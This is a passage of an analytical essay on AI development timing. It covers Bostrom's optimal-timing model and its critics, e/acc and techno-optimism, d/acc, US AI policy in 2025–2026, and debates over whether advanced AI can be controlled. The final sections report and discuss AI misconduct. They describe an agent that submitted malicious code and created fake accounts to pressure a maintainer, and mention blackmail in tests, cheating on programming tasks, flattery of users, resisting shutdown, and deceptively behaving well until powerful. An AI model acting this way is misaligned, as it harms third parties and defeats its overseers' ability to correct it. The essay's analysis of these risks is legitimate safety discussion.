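3. After another year it is 20%, and the best choice is to launch.

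The three and a half months with the finished system reduce the risk by a larger proportion than the previous five years did. So if people could also choose when AGI arrives, their best choice in the model would be to build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. That is six percentage points more risk than if they had waited five years to build it, but it avoids the deaths that would occur during that wait. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

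This depends on the burst of safety progress being real, and its size is assumed rather than measured. It also requires developers to stop after racing towards AGI. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he says the current leader is only a few months ahead. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast that lead, so rivals would have to pause too. Racing towards AGI would make this harder if it narrowed the gap between the leading companies.

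The best length for the pause also depends on what researchers find in safety tests. When Bostrom adds these tests to the scenario and assumes that nobody knows the starting risk, the average wait rises from 1.3 years to 3.2 and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results let developers launch sooner, but this benefit disappears if developers ignore the results.

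### Who dies during the wait

Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live, even though most people die in old age. For 8.2 billion people, that means about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day.

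The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year, not the 2.5% used in the basic model. With the actual rate, and with the risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 6%, not 19%. The best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 if it starts at 50%. The true waits are somewhat shorter because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. The 97% limit doesn't change, since it depends only on the average number of years people have left.

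An average also hides the different interests of old and young people. In rich countries roughly 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, compared with about 0.1% of 30-year-olds. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, an 80-year-old does best with a launch within two or three years, while a 30-year-old should prefer to wait two decades or more. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore launch sooner than his other results suggest. He expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because people love both their grandparents and their grandchildren.

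Progress in ordinary medicine would also mean fewer deaths during a delay. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and the risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 with a lower discount rate. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he admits that they could postpone the best launch date considerably. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

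### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), because there he counted everyone who might ever live. The title refers to the lives that humanity forgoes by being slow to develop the technology to support them. That loss is huge, but extinction would be far worse, because it would forgo all future lives while a delay forgoes only a small share of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste just 1% of it, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for that.

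Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, as Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!*. By that standard, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, but if only people alive today count, the reduction would have to be about three-quarters of a percentage point.

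Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't delay AGI forever, since a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with other dangers, and tends to increase it otherwise. Bostrom's method gives a rough estimate of the best delay for such a person. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years. If the other dangers carry a 1% chance instead, it is about 17 years.

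Critics of the 2026 paper mostly objected that it leaves out future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the resulting outlook "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

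Habryka accepted that governments favour the living but pointed out that this is far from being indifferent to extinction. He is right that the difference matters, even if people value future generations only modestly. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%.

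### Wealth against survival

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with economic growth as the main benefit. In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant extinction risk each year people use it, and a planner decides when to stop. As Bostrom notes, the planner's choice depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value.

Suppose each year of using AI raises people's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction, and they value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the gain, so they should keep using AI. As they get richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop once they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

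| How much better off each doubling of consumption makes people | When they should stop | How much richer they are by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | After 40 years | 55 times as rich | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | After about 4.5 years | 1.6 times as rich | 4% |

Abundance alone is therefore a weak reason to gamble if people soon have most of what they want. In Jones's model, the risk worth taking is much greater if AI also reduces ordinary deaths, because people then gain years of life as well as money, and getting richer doesn't make those years less valuable.

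### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions asking people whether they want to take the risk. He thinks a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he says goes too far even for him.

Häggström also thinks that most people don't want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He doubts that the average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he expects most people would find the question absurd. He calls it paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on people for the sake of longer lives, even if one thinks they are confused about what is good for them.

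Häggström cites no survey for this guess, but it is plausible. Bostrom has some evidence that old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. But this shows that people strongly value the life they already have, which is as much a reason to avoid risking it as to extend it.

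Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a similar objection to the surgery comparison, saying it leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but may want someone to analyse the options first. He considers his analysis useful whoever ought to decide, and expects that the actual decision won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process.

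That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails because a surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse. A launch would affect 8.2 billion people with very different prospects, and a 30-year-old couldn't opt out of a launch that suits an 80-year-old. Delay has the same problem, since nobody asks the 80-year-old before postponing a possible cure. A majority vote would settle who decides, but it would still override one of them.

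Much of this dispute depends on whether delay harms anyone. One reader of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Another answered that a patient can sue the factory that gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If they are right, a death from a reckless launch should count for more than a death during a delay, but Bostrom's models count them equally.

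Another reader pointed out that, under the simple test, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, even though, unlike the first, it is sure to leave survivors. Bostrom answered that the test was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between selecting people to kill and allowing a technology to develop, and notes that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

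Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to count only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him publish an argument for speed and disown it when challenged. The accusation of bad faith goes too far, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and again before his first calculation. But he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire but gives no similar list for haste. Counting future generations might well reverse the advice. Bostrom had planned to include that view, but he left it for later work that he says "might never get done".

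## The accelerationist argument and its influence on policy

Bostrom would build AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely. Accelerationists don't want the pause. Some argue from physics that the universe tends towards growth, and others argue from economics that markets will correct whatever goes wrong. Governments have given far more attention to the economic argument.

### The physics behind e/acc

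Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 (The New Atlantis, *Tech Strikes Back*). Its full name, effective accelerationism, mocks effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and which funds much AI safety work. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, Verdon said the founders had "decided to troll them a bit" (diyhpl.us, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

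The doctrine itself is serious. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Physics favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life does this, and evolution and intelligence make it better at doing so.
3. Markets do the same for a whole civilisation, because resources flow to the organisations that make the best use of them. Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence".
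4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider particles that exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside force keeps supplying energy. They compare the chances of the particles ending up in arrangement A or arrangement B:

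ln(P_A/P_B) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. S measures internal disorder. R is the logarithm of the chance of returning to the starting point, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by the temperature, and Φ grows with how much that heat varies between attempts. All else being equal, the arrangement that reliably releases more heat on the way is exponentially more likely.

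In a simple example, a particle sits between two barriers of equal height, and an outside force rhythmically raises and lowers the left barrier along with the resting place beyond it. If the barriers are ten times the typical thermal energy, then by the formula a jump to the left is about 27 times as likely as a jump to the right, averaged over a cycle. Only jumps to the left release heat.

But everything else is rarely equal. Perunov and colleagues warn that the path with the highest average dissipation isn't necessarily a likely one, since disorder, barriers and fluctuations also affect the odds. A system can use a lot of energy cycling through the same states, which raises Ψ and Φ together without moving it to a new state.

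The formula also concerns heat released along the way, which is a poor guide to how much energy the final arrangement will capture. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, says the link to real physical systems is still somewhat controversial. He cites a simulation England worked on, where absorbed energy drove lasting chemical change but left the chemicals worse at absorbing energy. England has since helped develop a different theory, "rattling", which predicts that driven systems spend the most time in the configurations they leave most slowly. Calvert and Randall (2023), in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, worked out when that holds, and note that no local property of a configuration can determine how much time driven systems in general spend in it.

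The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and asks what it predicts about life. Earth would turn sunlight into heat even if nothing lived on it. Mercury is lifeless, but it dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth because it is closer to the Sun, though smaller. The comparison is rough, since plants change how much light a planet reflects, but it shows that total energy flow is a poor guide to where life appears. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside supplies it with energy. And if the goal were to produce entropy, throwing matter into a large black hole would produce more than any civilisation could.

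So England's work supports the modest claim that a steady supply of energy can help organised structures form. It doesn't support the idea that the universe favours intelligence, let alone capitalism.

### From what nature does to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't show what people should do, because, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, claims about what is don't by themselves imply what ought to be. High infant mortality was natural too, and people were right to resist it. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger organisms. Also, if people can choose to resist a tendency, it can't be much like gravity, and if they can't resist it, their help is unnecessary. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that an e/acc manifesto says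 the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", yet e/acc supporters put a lot of effort into opposing people who might stop it.

Verdon could argue more convincingly that life has to spread beyond one planet and keep adapting if it is to last, and that a society that tries to stand still will eventually fail. This argument starts from something most people value, the survival of life, and doesn't assume that the universe has a will. But it makes acceleration a means to survival, so it fails if going faster makes extinction more likely, as safety-focused people think it does.

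The argument about markets has a similar gap. Jezos and bayeslord cite Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics under which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of all firms grow by 2% a year and half by 10%. Average growth is 6%, and it rises to about 6.15% the next year because the faster firms make up a larger share of the total. If the rates are −2% and 14%, the average also starts at 6% but rises to about 6.6%. Variety speeds up selection, and a regulator who makes every firm behave alike removes that benefit. But "fitness" here means only growth, and a firm can grow by selling something harmful. Selection also requires survivors, so it can't correct a mistake that kills everyone.

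The founders of accelerationism say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and thinks minds must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. He isn't worried that these successors might be unconscious, because he expects conscious intelligence to outcompete the "zombie" kind, but this is a guess for which he gives no evidence. If he is wrong, the future he prefers could have enormous growth but no conscious beings to enjoy it.

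### Nick Land

The founders acknowledge a debt to Nick Land, a British philosopher who was already treating capitalism as a form of intelligence in the 1990s. In his much bleaker version, capital is something like an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human society, and he wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". His 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* warns readers that they will probably be too slow to think about the subject coherently and, as Blaze Media notes, denies any distinction between destroying capitalism and intensifying it.

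Verdon keeps Land's picture of capital as a mind but drops most of the dread. In his account, growth maintains civilisation and lets it spread to the stars. Left-wing accelerationists in the 2010s wanted to take over capitalism's technology and use it to end the need for work. Xenogothic, a writer in the wider accelerationist tradition, dismisses e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". That description fits e/acc's politics well, but not its post-humanism, which ordinary free-marketeers don't share.

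### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, both put "e/acc" in their online profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Jezos, bayeslord and Land among its recommended thinkers. But its argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and Andreessen insists that the "techno-capital machine" works for people.

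He starts from growth, which he thinks makes possible everything else people want. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth. Markets then determine which technologies get built, because no planner could gather the knowledge that prices reflect, and companies that serve customers badly lose to competitors. He concludes that any material problem, including one caused by technology, has a technological solution, and that the real danger is regulation that stops people from finding it.

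Marc Andreessen claims that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic", as quoted in Mother Jones. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. The estimate is a good reason to want innovation in general, but it is an average over past technologies and isn't evidence about one that might do exceptional harm.

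Nuclear power is his best example of caution doing damage. Countries that stopped building reactors burned more coal, which has killed far more people per unit of energy than nuclear power has. But nuclear power also shows a limit of markets. Prices correct errors well when the person who makes the error pays for it and survives to do better. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped what reactor owners would have to pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost others a thousand times as much.

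In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that e/acc relies on an eighteenth-century economic system to manage a twenty-first-century technology. They find its faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology. They also want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth. Many safety-focused people would reject that, but one can do so and still accept their criticism of unpriced risks.

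### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has been overwhelmingly good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought that both the speed and direction of progress matter, and that pursuing profit alone won't lead in the right direction. He proposed d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

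The idea is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Mountains helped the Swiss to stay free, whereas on the open steppe whoever attacked first tended to win. Buterin wants to build the equivalent of mountains:

- air filters and fast vaccine production against engineered diseases
- software whose security people can prove mathematically
- tools that help the public spot false claims without giving one authority the power to decide what is true

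In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observes that Buterin's position combines ideas people usually consider opposed, and that neither "slow down" nor "go faster" describes it.

The weakness of Buterin's defensive accelerationism is that many technologies can be used for both attack and defense. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, and better knowledge of viruses helps people make them as well as stop them. It is also unclear what would defend people against a superintelligence. Buterin, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, seems to accept this. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. By then his position was closer to support for a conditional pause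 than to Verdon's accelerationism.

Buterin and Verdon debated AI acceleration on a podcast that Andreessen's firm, a16z, republished as *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026). According to the summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, they discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, and whether open source and decentralisation can keep power spread out. Both worry about concentrated power, but Buterin also fears that humans could lose control of the AI itself.

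### Who would hold the power

The accelerationists' most persuasive argument against safety rules is that they would concentrate power. In the 2023 conversation with Andreessen, one of the founders objected to giving "the keys to a few hall monitors". A licence takes a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's, and volunteers who publish free models can't afford one. If only a few approved companies may build the strongest AI, a government that wants to spy on people or silence them needs to pressure only those few. Jezos and bayeslord add that a centrally run system has no protection against corrupt leaders.

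Safety-focused people reply that rules can exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models largely does this by placing its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They also argue that training a leading model already costs so much that only a handful of companies can compete, with or without licences. Finally, they warn that an uncontrolled race might end with one company or government owning a superintelligence, which would concentrate power more than any licensing office would.

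These points answer the objection to modest rules better than they answer the objection to a global ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient methods, and would have countries destroy a rogue data centre as a last resort. Whoever ran that system would have very wide powers of inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they expect everyone to die otherwise. Someone who puts the danger at 1% could reasonably think the inspectors are a greater threat.

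### The race with China

Andreessen argued in 2023 that China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population, and that America and its allies must therefore win the AI race. In his view, slowing down would only give the lead to a worse regime.

Whether this follows depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth -5, and a catastrophe is worth -100 to each country. If China has stopped, America gains by racing alone only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%. Above that, both countries do best by stopping together. But if China races regardless, the danger exists whatever America does, and America would rather win than lose. An agreement is therefore worth making when the risk is high, but each side needs proof that the other is keeping to it.

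Advocates of a treaty think chips can provide that proof, because very few factories make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Sceptics reply that better algorithms will reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. Safety-focused people who doubt that a treaty is possible, such as Amodei, would keep advanced chips away from China and use the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously. That only works if China can't steal the models, because otherwise racing to get ahead mostly advances both countries.

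### What each side asks of governments

| Who | What they want | What their critics fear |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and his allies | One light national standard that overrides state laws, and no licences | Nobody checks for dangers until after the harm |
| Buterin | Money and encouragement for defensive technology, with liability and an emergency brake on chips | Defence may not keep up |
| Amodei | A slowdown lasting no longer than America's lead over China | It may be too short, or may protect the leading companies |
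| The 2025 statement on superintelligence | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Work moves into secret, or the ban never ends |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A treaty that halts the most advanced AI everywhere, enforced by force if necessary | Global surveillance, and war over a data centre |

The two sides have fought hardest over pre-emption, the federal override of state laws. A company that has to satisfy fifty different laws faces higher costs. But Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and removing the state laws before it does would leave very little in their place.

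### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The accelerationists did well at first. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety, which had made developers report safety tests of their largest models. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen's firm, advised the White House on AI. In July the administration published a plan, "Winning the Race", which promised faster permits for data centres and fewer rules. The plan also called for research into how AI models work and tests of whether they could help someone make weapons.

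Congress was less willing. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Many Republicans cared more about protecting children and states' rights than about speeding up AI development. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This is a weaker measure than the ban would have been, since a president can't repeal a state's law by himself.

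Both sides of this dispute have put money into politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. The donors on both sides have commercial interests in AI. Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, and Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* notes that Verdon's company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware.

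The administration also did not follow the China argument consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the revenue. These chips are far better than any Nvidia could previously sell in China. The decision is hard to reconcile with either the belief that America must win at all costs or a desire to slow the race.

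In 2026 the government began to intervene directly. A June order set up a voluntary system for giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

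On 29 September the White House and leading developers signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

An accelerationist could welcome the absence of a safety statute and of any limit on how capable models may become. But the arrangement also includes early government access and outside auditors, which accelerationists had spent three years opposing, and a department that can withdraw a product at will closely resembles the overseers they warned about. Safety-focused people got some of the checks they wanted, but no law makes those checks binding. A company can leave a voluntary accord, and officials with no published standard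 can be lenient to a friend or harsh to a critic.

It is hard to say how much of this came from accelerationist ideas. Republicans favoured light regulation and competition with China long before e/acc existed. Andreessen's money and contacts probably mattered more than his manifesto, and there is little sign that e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics persuaded anyone in government. Even optimists can draw different political conclusions from the same physics. At a 2026 conference that Worth describes, Al Gore cited the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on how flows of energy create order, then argued that the public should decide what AI is for.

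### One family of ideologies?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people who rush towards AGI and people who fear it want the same utopia and disagree about how to reach it, while both neglect those whom AI already harms. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the members all want to perfect or replace humanity and fill space with its descendants. Torres regards e/acc as closely related to these movements.

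Accelerationists and safety advocates share some history, since Yudkowsky began on the extropians' mailing list, and they also share some values. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* points out that an effective altruist who wants to maximise conscious experience, whoever has it, has trouble objecting in principle to Verdon's indifference about whether humans survive.

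James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticised the thesis in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing to transhumanism's left-wing tradition. In 2024, the writer Ozy Brennan objected to treating such different groups as one bundle. Many effective altruists give mainly to malaria prevention and similar causes, which have nothing to do with colonising space. Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examined 14 texts published by AI executives between 2017 and 2025. It found a broad range of attitudes even among these executives, with the differences widening after ChatGPT appeared. Signatories of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence included Steve Bannon and a Vatican adviser, who belong to none of the seven movements.

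Sharing an origin with other beliefs also doesn't make a belief false. Whether advanced AI might kill everyone doesn't depend on who first worried about it. Gebru and Torres have another argument that doesn't rely on history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can specify the conditions in which it has to be safe. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom they count among the utopians, would similarly allow narrow systems, such as those for medicine, while halting general ones.

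## Whether advanced AI will be controllable

The case for building AGI quickly is much stronger if people will be able to control it, and experts disagree widely about whether they will. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some of their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. LeCun's is 0%, Hinton's is about 50% and Yudkowsky's is almost 100%.

### The argument from misaligned aims

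Yudkowsky and Soares give the strongest version of the safety-focused argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has three main steps:

1. **Training shapes what an AI does without settling what it aims at.** Suppose people press an approval button whenever a model makes them happy. A model that aims at happy people and one that aims at a pressed button will behave the same way during training, so rewarding good behaviour doesn't separate them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who found enough to eat and ended up with people who love ice cream.
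2. **Many different aims give an AI a reason to seek power.** Whatever it is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it has money and computers and nobody switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Such an AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them, because their deaths could be a side effect of its plans.
3. **People may be unable to correct a failure.** They can test their methods only on AI too weak to defeat them. The same methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could.

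In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote the book's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Moderate disagreements about each step of the argument can produce a very large disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. With three steps, someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 51%, while someone who gives each 30% should put it below 3%.

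### Whether training gives developers control

Machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the first step in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

Belrose and Pope argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents and teachers have over children, most of whom turn out decent even though adults can only praise, punish and persuade them. Developers calculate how a small change to each of a network's billions of parameters would affect its answers, then adjust them all to improve those answers. They can also copy a model, put it through the same situation thousands of times and go back to an earlier version. Belrose and Pope think training would remove any secret plot a model formed, because the parts of the network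 that maintained the plot could be improving the model's score instead. They also expect models to learn human values early in training, before the models are capable of scheming, because human writing is full of moral judgements.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, use the same point against the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and none of what a person learns. Training a network is more like teaching a person, and people tend to absorb what their culture teaches. If everyone around a child thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will probably grow up thinking so too.

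That example is less reassuring than it looks. Medieval Europe had such a rule, and some merchants who had grown up with it disguised interest as profit on currency exchange. They had learned what other people would condemn and worked around it. Developers face a similar problem. They can change every parameter in a network, but they can't yet tell what most of the parameters do, so they have to judge the model by its behaviour. Training will therefore also reinforce answers that only look honest.

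The EA Forum post *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that a model can learn what people value without acting on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across an example in July 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's tests. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

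Belrose and Pope could reply that the developer can train this behaviour away, and AISI did find that newer Claude models attacked less. Belrose and Pope's argument is strongest for AI whose work people can still judge. One reader who replied to Byrnes's post was also very optimistic about staying safe with models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about much smarter AI. Developers can adjust much smarter AI just as directly, but may no longer be able to tell which of its answers to reward.

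### Safety through engineering

LeCun thinks the debate is premature. In 2024 he compared it to demanding to know in 1925 how to make long-haul jets safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of engineering, without a general theory of safety, and he expects the same of AI. He also rejects the second step of the argument. In his view, people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and a machine will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. He would give an AI fixed objectives that limit every plan it makes, such as a rule that a household robot holding a knife must not wave its arm near people.

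Safety-focused researchers reply that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an evolved drive for dominance. A system that plans well will try to prevent its own shutdown if that would stop it from finishing its task. LeCun's fixed objectives could prevent this only if engineers could write them correctly. "Don't wave the knife near people" is fairly easy to specify, but "don't harm anyone" isn't, and a planner that is very good at satisfying a rule as written will find any gap in it.

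LeCun's reassurance also applies only to the kind of AI he wants to build. He has argued that chatbots, which write one token at a time, can't be made controllable. The leading companies have kept building on that method, so his argument is a reason to worry about their systems, even if he is right about his own designs.

Barnett and colleagues apply a version of the argument to today's models. Cars, planes and electricity all became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. OpenAI used the same process to make its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without discovering a general solution to alignment. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue because they don't think AI will jump from powerless to unstoppable. They compare it to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but nowhere near able to conquer the world. They expect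 AI to pass through a similar stage, during which people can watch and correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves. The dragons roast their owners once they are big enough, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can learn anything about safety from imaginary animals. The story's point is that an AI that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until it could win. A gradual rise in power gives people more chances to fix faults, but only the faults that appear before the AI becomes too powerful to correct. Aircraft engineers never had that problem, because a cracked wing doesn't deliberately hide its fault from inspectors. They could also learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people at most.

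Gradual progress might also leave little time to correct AI. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR thinks it has begun to do at Anthropic, the period when AI is powerful but still correctable could be short.

### Whether predictions of doom can be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory that no observation could refute. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its developers never trained it for, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that one could argue the same way about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign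 of a plot.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. This evidence is six kinds of bad conduct by AI systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattery of users. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues see them as typical human behavior. They argue, for example, that a chatbot that praised Hitler was copying something people have done.

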